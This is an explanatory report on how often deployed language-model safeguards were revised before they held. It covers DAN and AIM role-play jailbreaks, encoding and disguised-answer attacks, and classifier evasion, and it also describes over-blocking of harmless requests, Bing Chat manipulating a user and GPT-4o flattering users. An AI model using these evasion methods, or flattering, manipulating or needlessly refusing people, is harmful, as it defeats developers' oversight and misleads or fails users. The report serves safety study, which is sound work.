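# How many revisions deployed language model safeguards needed before they held

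## What counts as a revision, and when a safeguard has held

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text. They can repeat or work out dangerous information from it, such as how to make a chemical weapon or break into a company's computers. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a deployed model from producing harmful output. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain. Users have been finding jailbreaks since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and developers respond by changing the safeguard. Developers also authorise people to attack the safeguard so that they can find its weaknesses before others do, which is called red-teaming.

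A revision is a change that a developer makes to a safeguard after testing or releasing it, because it failed or blocked too much. The successive versions of one safeguard form a lineage, and the first version counts as zero revisions. This report counts the revisions made before the safeguard held. That number depends heavily on the counting rules, since developers describe their changes and test the results in different ways.

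### How a request passes through the safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a safeguard against weapons questions whose rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A chatbot that has to follow these rules can go wrong at several points between receiving a request and answering or declining it.

The system prompt comes first. It contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's text in every conversation. It might tell the model to help with cooking and avoid the topic of weapons. But the instructions and the user's text reach the model as a single stream. As the newsletter The Main Thread explains, there is no reliable way to mark one part of that stream as trusted and the rest as material the model should never obey. A user can therefore write text that competes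 with the developer's instructions.

Developers also train the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is called refusal training. Ideally the model learns to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that use the same words, but it may just learn to avoid certain words. LY Corporation, a Japanese internet company, cites research in which a model trained this way refused to explain how to "terminate" a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. When a safeguard blocks a harmless request like this one, it is called a false positive.

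Classifiers are separate, automated checks on the conversation. An input classifier reads the question, and an output classifier reads the answer while the model is still writing it and can cut it off. The developer decides what they block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a deliberate "safety margin" for Claude Fable 5, a model released in June 2026. The model's classifiers also block requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. A wide enough margin around chemistry might block the mustard recipe.

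Classifiers also miss harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack on Anthropic's earlier system. In one, the attacker scatters the pieces of a harmful request through harmless text, and the input classifier passes it. In the other, the attacker gets the model to answer in disguised language, which can look innocent to an output classifier that isn't given the question. The same researchers found that infrastructure bugs could also act as jailbreaks, because a classifier can't catch text that never reaches it.

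There may be further layers of safeguards outside the conversation. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that uses identity checks, account bans and a bounty for reported jailbreaks. A classifier can fail while the account ban still works, so a report of a failure means little unless we know which layer failed.

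### Four kinds of revision

The smallest revision is a patch for one reported attack. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a way to get Fable 5 to do security work that its classifiers should have blocked. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block that technique and says the technique now fails in over 99% of cases, but the classifier also produces more false positives in ordinary coding. This counts as a patch, even though it involved training, because it targeted one report.

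Retraining is a separate category, in which the developer trains the model or the classifier on broader material so that it can handle a whole class of attacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an example. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models, found a set of universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI then improved the system and measured it against the whole set.

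In a redesign, the developer changes what the safeguard examines or how its parts fit together. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output checks with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer together with the question that led to it. In an earlier and more drastic case, a year of testing by the British and American governments turned up a universal jailbreak so severe, according to CyberScoop, that Anthropic restructured its entire safeguard architecture instead of patching it. A redesign counts as one revision, just as a small patch does, so a low count does not imply little work.

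Loosening a safeguard means changing it to block less. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. In August 2026, the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

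Loosening is counted separately from other revisions because no attacker has defeated the safeguard, and including it would make the safeguard look weaker than it proved to be. Any claim that the safeguard has held must still be dated from the latest loosening, because the new boundary lies closer to the harmful material and nobody has attacked it yet. Anthropic checked that its new biology classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use requests, but a red-teaming result for the stricter version does not automatically apply to the looser one. When one release both tightens and loosens a safeguard, it is categorized by the failure that prompted it. Cunningham and colleagues' system, for example, counts as a redesign. It was harder to break than its predecessor and also refused less of the real traffic (0.05% against 0.073%).

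It makes more sense to count the failures a developer has responded to than the updates it has shipped. If a developer ships several updates against the same jailbreak, and nobody publishes a new failure in between, they count as one revision. The resulting figure is a minimum. Counting every update would reflect the update schedule more than how hard the safeguard was to get right. For example, the developer that Clymer and colleagues imagine adds every newly found jailbreak to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours, which would count as 365 revisions a year.

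### Three standards of "held"

Anyone can say that a safeguard works. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommend that developers state what a safeguard must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they assume. "Held" accordingly means that the safeguard resisted a stated kind of attacker, with a stated effort, for a stated time. Claims of this sort come in three strengths:

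1. The reported attack no longer works.
2. Later attacks of the same class fail too.
3. A stated attacker, with a stated effort over a stated time, finds no universal jailbreak.

A developer can check standard 1 by running the reported attack again. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much weaker this standard is than standard 2. They took six known attack strategies, showed a defence one successful example of each, and had a language model write about a thousand imitations per strategy as extra training material. With the best defence, a retrained input classifier, attacks using the same strategies succeeded 99.6% less often and unseen variants 93.6% less often. Of every thousand attacks that used to work, roughly four still got through in the first case and 64 in the second. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose, so the gain did not come from indiscriminate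 blocking.

However, the researchers created the variants themselves. An adaptive attacker, who knows or learns how the safeguard works and designs the attack to defeat it, would probably have done better than 64.

Developers cite standard 3 to show that a safeguard is strong, but the result depends on the test conditions and can change with a different attacker. In the first test of Anthropic's classifiers, the company reported that 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, with a reward of up to $15,000 on offer, and nobody found a single jailbreak that answered all ten test questions. One of the later systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested survived their bounty programme without a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

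The date of a result also matters, because testing cannot cover attack methods that do not yet exist. Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the final system in the same work without finding a universal jailbreak, a result published in January 2026. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that UK AISI developed a more powerful method of attack in February.

Effort is harder to compare because testing no longer relies only on human hours. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of GPU time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, and no one has a way to convert those hours into a skilled person's hours. Clymer and colleagues suggest plotting the time each tester spent against the number of harmful requests fulfilled. This gives more information than a yes-or-no result, but few published tests report it.

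Definitions of a "universal" jailbreak also vary. Anthropic's first test required detailed answers to all ten questions. Cunningham and colleagues used eight questions and required at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give; they also counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", which needed more than five answers. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compares models from several developers, counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one domain. An attack that answered six of eight questions would be a high-risk vulnerability under Cunningham and colleagues' scheme but, at exactly 75%, would fall just short of the Leaderboard's threshold. Anthropic has also drafted a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, on which breadth is one of four factors. Some tests require detail because an attack can get past the safeguard and still produce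 a poor answer. When Cunningham and colleagues ran two disguising attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

A stricter standard, that no jailbreak ever works, would be of no use for counting revisions because no lineage has met it yet. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspects perfect resistance is not currently possible for any model.

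### One invented lineage, counted three ways

Imagine a classifier with the following first year.

| Month | Event | Developer's response |
|---|---|---|
| January | Release | Version 1 |
| February | A user reports a jailbreak that relies on disguised wording | Version 2 blocks it (patch) |
| April | Another user gets through with a different disguise | Version 3, trained on many disguises, stops this one and later ones (retraining) |
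| June | Customers complain about blocked cookery questions | Version 4 blocks less (loosening) |
| August | A hired team finds a universal jailbreak of another class in 40 hours | Version 5 reads question and answer together (redesign) |
| September to November | 200 bounty hunters spend 2,000 hours and find no universal jailbreak | None |

The developer could truthfully announce any of four revision counts. By standard 1 the safeguard held after one revision, because version 2 stopped the attack reported in February. By standard 2 it took two, because attacks with disguised wording kept working until version 3. By standard 3 it took three, with the loosening counted separately. Including the loosening brings the total to four.

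Suppose that in December a team of experts with automated tools breaks version 5. The count is still three against bounty hunters, but against experts it is more than three by an unknown number. An unfinished lineage like this needs its own statistical treatment. The universal jailbreak of August may also have worked only because the June loosening made version 4 block less, and nobody can know unless someone tries it on version 3.

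### What the public record leaves out

Real lineages are much less tidy than the table, mainly because much of the work happens before release, so the first public version may already have been revised many times. From May to August 2025, UK AISI attacked OpenAI's prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testing began again, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI mentions more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to product fixes, some to changes in policy enforcement and some to further classifier training, but OpenAI gives no list or dates, so they could amount to three revisions or fifteen. Anthropic gave government testers access at various stages of model development, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), but it writes only that it "iterated on many different approaches" for its 2026 classifier system.

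A developer can change a classifier after release without telling anyone. Anthropic came closest to acknowledging this when it said that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers "might change over time" in response to feedback and experience. Outsiders may notice that an old jailbreak has stopped working without knowing when it stopped or whether anyone meant to block it.

Some successful attacks never become public. A criminal with a working jailbreak has good reason to keep it secret, and many of the people whom developers pay to find jailbreaks are contractually bound to do the same. Under OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, which opened in April 2026, a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and private, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. There are decent reasons to keep ways of extracting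 weapons information secret, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a programme found nothing or a dozen universal jailbreaks.

Both gaps make safeguards look stronger than they were. Hidden revisions make the count too low, and hidden jailbreaks make a safeguard seem to have held for longer than it did. A smaller bias probably runs the other way, because a safeguard that nobody ever broke has no revisions and gets hardly any news coverage, so it is easy to overlook.

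A revision counts even when it is unknown whether the safeguard held afterwards. For example, UK AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI then pushed several updates, but The Decoder reports that a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying how well the final version held up.

The last difficulty is that developers seldom change only the safeguard. The *AI Security Leaderboard* reports that testers with expert guidance found universal jailbreaks in biology for xAI's Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, while they found as many as before or more in every other domain. A better biology safeguard would explain the improvement in biology, but so might a new model that responds differently to the same prompts. The test results alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

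Cunningham and colleagues compared systems from one company, but the older system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and its replacement guarded Claude Opus 4. They consider this difference minor because earlier work had shown that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. That argument is fair for systems built around classifiers, but it does not apply to refusal training, where the model and the safeguard are the same thing. They also changed the test for the two later systems, replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving the attackers sample questions with the marking schemes. Those changes should have made the attackers' work easier, so the low number of successes against the later systems is, if anything, more impressive than it looks, but it does not measure the classifier alone.

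## Refusal training and the first jailbreak patches, 2022–2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, its main safeguard was refusal training. Fixing a gap in that training usually meant training the model again, and OpenAI seldom said when it had done so. The record of these revisions therefore consists of a few statements from OpenAI, much guesswork on Reddit, and some experiments in which researchers tried the same prompts on older and newer versions of the models.

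### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns only to predict the next piece of text. This training does not teach it to treat dangerous questions, such as those about making mustard gas, differently from harmless ones. OpenAI turned such a model into an assistant using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. People first write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains on those. Then the model produces several answers to each request, and people rank them.

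A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings by giving every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*)), so people should choose an answer with a two-point lead 88% of the time. When the people ranking answers prefer a polite refusal to instructions for making mustard gas, similar refusals get high scores.

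In the last step, fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. Put simply, the training maximises this sum:

reward − β × (drift from the earlier model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text)

The developer chooses the weights β and γ. The drift term keeps the model from settling on odd strings of words that happen to score well, and the last term preserves what the model learned in pretraining. Training therefore encourages refusal as one habit among several, and no one writes a rule that the model cannot break.

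Any gaps in the instructions given to the people who rank answers carry over into the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says such gaps could lead the model to give advice on committing crimes or to refuse innocuous requests. An early version of GPT-4 would not say where to find cheap cigarettes. To correct both faults, OpenAI had GPT-4 itself grade answers during training against a written rubric that distinguished proper refusals from evasive ones and harmful answers from safe ones. The model earned reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering requests that OpenAI knew to be harmless. More than 50 experts also attacked the model, and OpenAI used their findings to collect further training data, for instance on the synthesis of dangerous chemicals.

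OpenAI reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for disallowed content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. This is a relative reduction, so if GPT-3.5 had answered 50 out of 100 such requests, GPT-4 would have answered nine. GPT-4 also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive requests, such as those for medical advice. On a standard toxicity test, it produced toxic text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI acknowledged that some jailbreaks still worked and recommended monitoring for abuse and "a pipeline for fast iterative model improvement", so it already expected to make revisions.

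### Why the refusals were patchy

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traced jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this kind of training, one of which it called competing objectives. A model learns to follow instructions and write plausible text as well as to refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can word a request so that refusing would conflict with the first two objectives. One attack used style rules that made it harder to refuse, and GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of the test requests. When the researchers kept the format but reversed the rules, the figure fell to zero. The reversed prompt was just as long and just as odd, so the rules themselves must have caused the harmful answers.

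The other weakness is mismatched generalisation. A model is trained on a much wider range of text than its refusal training covers, so it picks up skills that nobody considered when collecting examples of harmful requests. It may learn to decode text in a computer encoding, for example, even though its refusal training used only plain language. Wei and colleagues put harmful requests into one such encoding, and GPT-4 answered 34% of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, answered only 3%, mostly because it could not decode the text. A developer who patches every known gap can therefore still open new ones by releasing a more capable model.

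The full experiment tested about 30 ways of prompting GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. The researchers took 32 harmful requests from the developers' red-teaming, which had informed the models' safety training. When asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one of them and Claude answered none. The best attack on GPT-4, a combination of several simple ones, worked on 94% of the requests, and the best attack on Claude worked on 84%. For every request, at least one attack worked on each model. The researchers also tried 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks, and at least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude. They graded the answers by hand and counted any that were on topic, without checking whether they were correct, so the figures measure only how often refusals failed.

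Claude's results also show that a revision aimed at a single class of attack can block most of that class. Wei and colleagues found evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role play. AIM, a popular role-play prompt, worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and on none with Claude. The researchers write that every role-play attack failed against Claude, although their own results list one that worked on 9% of requests. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless request placed inside one of these prompts, and it did not stop attacks that used encodings or combinations of tricks.

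This explanation of jailbreaks remains a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly because they could not inspect how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained their models. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called it a "prominent hypothesis" and described the causes of such failures as insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still treated mismatched generalisation as something to test, and did so by combining attacks that a model could resist one at a time. If the hypothesis is right, more examples of refusals can fill gaps in what the training covers but will not prevent all jailbreaks, because the conflict between helping and refusing is part of the training objective itself.

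### DAN, version by version

DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", was a prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character free of OpenAI's rules. The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) credits it to a college student with the Reddit name walkerspider, who wrote it in about an hour, according to Business Insider. Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT DAN 5.0 Jailbreak*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of internet culture, names a different Reddit user as the first to post instructions. Its dates for most of the versions are useful but not authoritative. The table lists them alongside the model changes that OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT release notes*.

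| Date | Version of the prompt | Change to the model that OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2022 | DAN 1.0 | "less likely to refuse to answer questions" |
| 16 December 2022 | DAN 2.0 | None |
| 9 January 2023 | DAN 3.0 | Better general quality and factual accuracy |
| 30 January 2023 | None | Better factual accuracy and mathematics |
| 4 February 2023 | DAN 5.0 | None |

The only announced change to refusals loosened them, and it came on the day that Know Your Meme gives for the first DAN prompt. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022) suggested that OpenAI had probably fine-tuned the model on feedback from its first users. The release notes up to the end of 2023 do not mention DAN or jailbreaks. OpenAI did use them to announce at least one other failure. In July 2023, it temporarily switched off ChatGPT's web browsing because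 the feature sometimes displayed content in ways the company did not want.

Everything else about OpenAI's response to DAN comes from users. The Washington Post reports that within days of the first post, some users found that ChatGPT refused certain questions, including ones about covid-19, even when it was playing DAN. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and gave the new version a new number. By February, asking ChatGPT to "pretend" was no longer enough, and DAN 5.0 added a scoring game that pressed the model to stay in character. Users suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes one by one. OpenAI declined the newspaper's request for comment. Know Your Meme states as fact that OpenAI "cracked down" around the time of DAN 3.0, but cites no statement from the company.

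The users had reason to be suspicious. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told the Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week. The release notes list three model updates between 15 December and 4 February, just over seven weeks. If OpenAI kept to Murati's schedule, it left more than half of its updates unannounced. *MIT Technology Review* reported that OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data, hoping the model would learn to ignore them (quoted in Willison, 2023).

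OpenAI acted against users as well as prompts. In *Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023), a spokesperson said the company learned from how people used its models and would warn, suspend or even ban those who kept breaking its rules. Metz also found that an older role-play prompt, "evil confidant", worked only occasionally on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues later got no harmful answers with that prompt in their 32 requests.

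But none of this links a particular update to a particular DAN prompt. DAN 2.0 appeared one day after DAN 1.0, a very short time for a company to notice a prompt and retrain a model against it, and Know Your Meme attributes the new version to problems with the original. An update meant to improve something else, such as factual accuracy, could also have broken a prompt. ChatGPT's answers to the same question also vary, so some users will have seen a prompt fail by chance and blamed a patch.

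### Old prompts on new models

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, dating from December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Most of the people who shared jailbreaks were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared one, 79% did so only once, but 28 kept refining theirs for more than 100 days.

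The researchers then grouped similar prompts into families and took five from each of the 11 largest, 55 in all. They combined these with 390 questions that OpenAI's usage policy prohibited and asked each question five times. On the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, the jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 99.8% of the time. The average overstates the jailbreaks' effect, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without one. Many of those were about topics such as political campaigning or financial advice, where the model rarely refused. The effect is clearer for questions about fraud, where GPT-3.5 answered 0.7% without a jailbreak and 63% with one.

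Separate filters from this period added little protection. OpenAI's moderation tool lowered the average success rate of jailbreaks by 9 percentage points, and two filters from other developers lowered it by 3 and 2 points.

Shen and colleagues also ran the same prompts on two later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average jailbreak | Best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
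| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, a user who added one of these jailbreaks was less likely to get an answer than one who asked directly. The model was no stricter about the questions themselves. It refused even to calculate 1 + 1 when the sum was placed inside one of the old prompts, so it was evidently reacting to the prompt. Shen and colleagues concluded that OpenAI might have added an undisclosed safeguard. If so, it was a shallow patch for known wordings. When the researchers changed 10% of the words, the best jailbreak's success rate rose again, from 48% to 86%. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to do better than the original prompt.

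It is harder to say how long any one prompt kept working, because a prompt can stay online long after it has stopped working. The earliest of the most effective prompts stayed online for more than 240 days. In the data collected by Shen and colleagues, the original DAN prompt and its close variants circulated from 8 January to 11 October 2023, though press accounts place their start some weeks earlier. The researchers think that OpenAI's patches may have ended their spread. Their tests show only that the prompts, as a group, worked about as well on the June version as on the March version, which was three and a half months older. These were fixed versions that OpenAI offered to software developers, and the live chatbot may have changed in between.

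Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) found the same lack of change in GPT-3.5 but a large change in GPT-4. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June 2023 versions of both models, first on their own and then with AIM, the role-play prompt that Wei and colleagues also tested. They labelled every response by hand and measured the share of questions that each model answered directly.

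| Model | Plain, March | Plain, June | With AIM, March | With AIM, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

GPT-4's fall from 78% to 31% on 100 questions is far too large to be chance, while GPT-3.5's four-point change could easily be. Chen and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably given GPT-4 a stronger safety layer in June. Their other results allow a less flattering explanation, because GPT-4 also became worse at following instructions in general. When told not to apologise or mention being an AI, it complied 74% of the time in March and 19% in June. A role-play jailbreak is a long set of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less faithfully may resist it partly by accident. GPT-4 also answered only 22% of the questions in ordinary opinion surveys, down from 98%, which suggests that the update made it more reserved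 in general.

As a precaution that few others took, Chen and colleagues ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on the survey questions to see how often its answers changed. They changed 2.8% of the time for the March version and 7% for the June version. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews their work and several later studies of changing chatbot behaviour, and notes that none reports how small a change it could detect.

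### How many revisions DAN took

OpenAI did not confirm any revision aimed at DAN, so the count depends on which evidence one accepts. Measurements show one clear change in GPT-3.5, between June and November 2023. Users' version numbers imply four revisions by February 2023, and five with the later change, assuming that DAN 4.0 existed and that each new version responded to something OpenAI had done. That is probably too many, given how quickly DAN 2.0 appeared. Neither count includes the loosening of 15 December 2022.

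| Standard | Counting measured changes | Counting users' versions too |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The reported attack no longer works | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Later attacks of the same class fail too | Not reached after 1 | Not reached after 5 |
| 3. A stated attacker finds no universal jailbreak | Not reached after 1 | Not reached after 5 |

The two counts agree on standard 1 but differ by about eleven months on when ChatGPT met it. Users reported that the first DAN prompt was failing within days, whereas the measurements show no improvement in GPT-3.5 until November 2023. The November version held against most public prompts, but only when people copied them unchanged. How long it held is unknown because Shen and colleagues tested that version only once. GPT-4 had not met standard 1 by June 2023; after one measured revision, the AIM prompt still got answers to 31 of the 100 questions.

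The rewording test shows that GPT-3.5 did not meet standard 2, since the reworded prompts belonged to the same class as those OpenAI had apparently blocked. GPT-3.5 also fell short of standard 3, because the best reworded prompt got answers to 86% of questions across 13 kinds of forbidden request, which makes it a universal jailbreak, and finding it took a handful of automatic rewordings of an already public prompt.

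## Fixing behaviour through the system prompt, 2023–2026

Training a model to refuse differently takes new examples, computing time and another round of tests. A developer can change the system prompt just by editing text. Developers therefore often try this first when a chatbot misbehaves in public, even though it doesn't change the trained model.

### Quick to change, easy to override

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out in *Who Controls the Conversation?* that a developer can edit a prompt instantly but cannot retrain a model that quickly. Within a few months, for example, Anthropic's prompt for Claude went from allowing creative writing with sexual or violent themes, within limits, to prohibiting such writing when it was graphic. *MechaHitler*, an 80,000 Hours documentary about the chatbot Grok, calls a prompt edit "the shallowest possible fix" and says that every way of changing the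 model itself takes much more time and money.

Prompt edits may also get less testing. Neumann and colleagues found that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their prompts and seem to write and change them ad hoc. A new sentence in a prompt can reach every user without the checks a new model would get.

A system prompt is a weak safeguard because it reaches the model in the same stream as the user's text, and only training makes the model likely to prioritise the developer's rules. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still just predicting the next word.

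### Training a model to rank its instructions

In April 2024, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, argued that language models treated every instruction as if it had the highest privilege. The paper contrasted this with a computer's operating system, which gives programs different privileges so that an ordinary program can't rewrite the core of the system. It proposed that models rank instructions by source and follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then material such as web pages, which can contain hidden instructions.

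A cooking assistant that has learned this ranking should follow its rule against discussing weapons even when a user says the rule no longer applies. To teach this, OpenAI created artificial conversations containing such conflicts and trained GPT-3.5 on them with example answers and human feedback, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

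The comparison with operating systems does not extend to enforcement. A computer's processor blocks a program that lacks the right privilege, whatever the program contains. A language model learns its ranking of instructions through training, so the ranking can fail in the same ways as refusal training.

*Control Illusion* (2025) gave models pairs of incompatible instructions, such as to answer entirely in English and entirely in French, and concluded that separating system and user prompts did not produce a reliable hierarchy. The conflicts were about formatting, and no attacker was involved. *IHEval* (2025) found that most errors came from models mistaking the lower-ranked instruction for the main task. Some models tried to follow both instructions. When one instruction asked for the verbs in a message and the other asked for a Spanish translation, Claude 3 Sonnet listed the verbs in Spanish.

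Models that reason at length before answering have more chances to notice a conflict between instructions, but also more steps at which they can fail. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of failure: the model overlooks an instruction, misjudges which one takes priority, or judges correctly in its reasoning but writes an answer that ignores that judgement. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) varied how forcefully the system prompt and the user stated their demands, and found that this changed how easily a user could take over a language-detection task. This suggests that models do not rank instructions purely by source.

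*IH-Benchmark* (2026) lists newer methods for enforcing the instruction hierarchy, including marking each piece of text with its source inside the model and reinforcement learning on conflicting instructions. But even a perfect hierarchy would only stop users from overriding the system prompt. It would not fix a bad system prompt, and bad prompts contributed to several of the failures described below.

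### Bing Chat's conversation limits, February and March 2023

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot based on an early version of GPT-4 to its Bing search engine. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* describes the chatbot calling one user an "enemy" and asking them to stop talking to it. The chatbot also told Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist, that it loved him, and tried to persuade him to leave his wife.

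Microsoft concluded that very long conversations confused the model. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. After five turns, users had to clear the conversation and start again. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* justified the limits by reporting that the vast majority of people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

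Microsoft's five-turn limit on conversations operated outside both the prompt and the model. It did not check whether a reply was harmful, so it also cut off every harmless conversation that ran past five turns. Many users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft loosened the limit in steps.

| Date, 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
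| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| By 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |

Bing Chat's strictest limit on conversation length lasted four days, and the limit doubled in less than three weeks. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reports that it also dropped from eight turns back to six for about a day in March, which a Microsoft executive called a "regression", meaning an accidental return to older behaviour.

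Microsoft therefore revised Bing Chat's safeguard once and loosened it four times. It is less clear whether the safeguard held. The same executive wrote that the longer limit "seems to be holding up fine", but gave no test results. Microsoft also said that it was continuing to improve the model. If longer conversations had become safer by March, the improved model may have been the reason, and the limit may only have given Microsoft time to improve it.

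### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to reduce the harm quickly. Less than a day later, on Monday, it began returning everyone to the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

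At first, the system prompt seemed to be the cause of the problem. An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, called the Sunday edit the "first fix" and said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) showed the differences between the two versions, using copies that a well-known jailbreaker had extracted. The earlier version told the model to "adapt to the user’s tone and preference".

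In a fuller explanation on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem mainly to training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. If that is right, OpenAI was using the Sunday edit to tell a model trained to please people to stop doing so. OpenAI said that the edit mitigated "much of the negative impact" but published no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how much it achieved.

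The flawed update had also passed OpenAI's tests. It did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for flattery and launched anyway. Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guidelines for model behaviour had a section against flattery. OpenAI later added an evaluation for it and made problems of this kind a reason to block a launch.

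The prompt edit and the rollback count as one revision because they addressed the same failure. The final remedy was the rollback to an older model. OpenAI also promised to refine its training methods and system prompts, so it did not give up on prompts as a safeguard.

### Grok's prompt, February to July 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok as a chatbot on the social network X, where it replies in public. In February 2025, Grok told users that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. xAI added a line to the prompt saying that "as an AI you are not allowed to make that choice". When Futurism's *Get Grokked* tested it, Grok deflected the question. But according to 80,000 Hours, users who pushed a little still got Grok to suggest that Trump should die. The edit stopped the reported question and failed against variants of it.

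That month users also found a line in the prompt instructing Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune, xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had acted without asking anyone, and said the company removed the line as soon as people pointed it out. The removal did not fully restore the old behaviour. In April tests, Grok still avoided repeating its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may also have been using fine-tuning or some other control.

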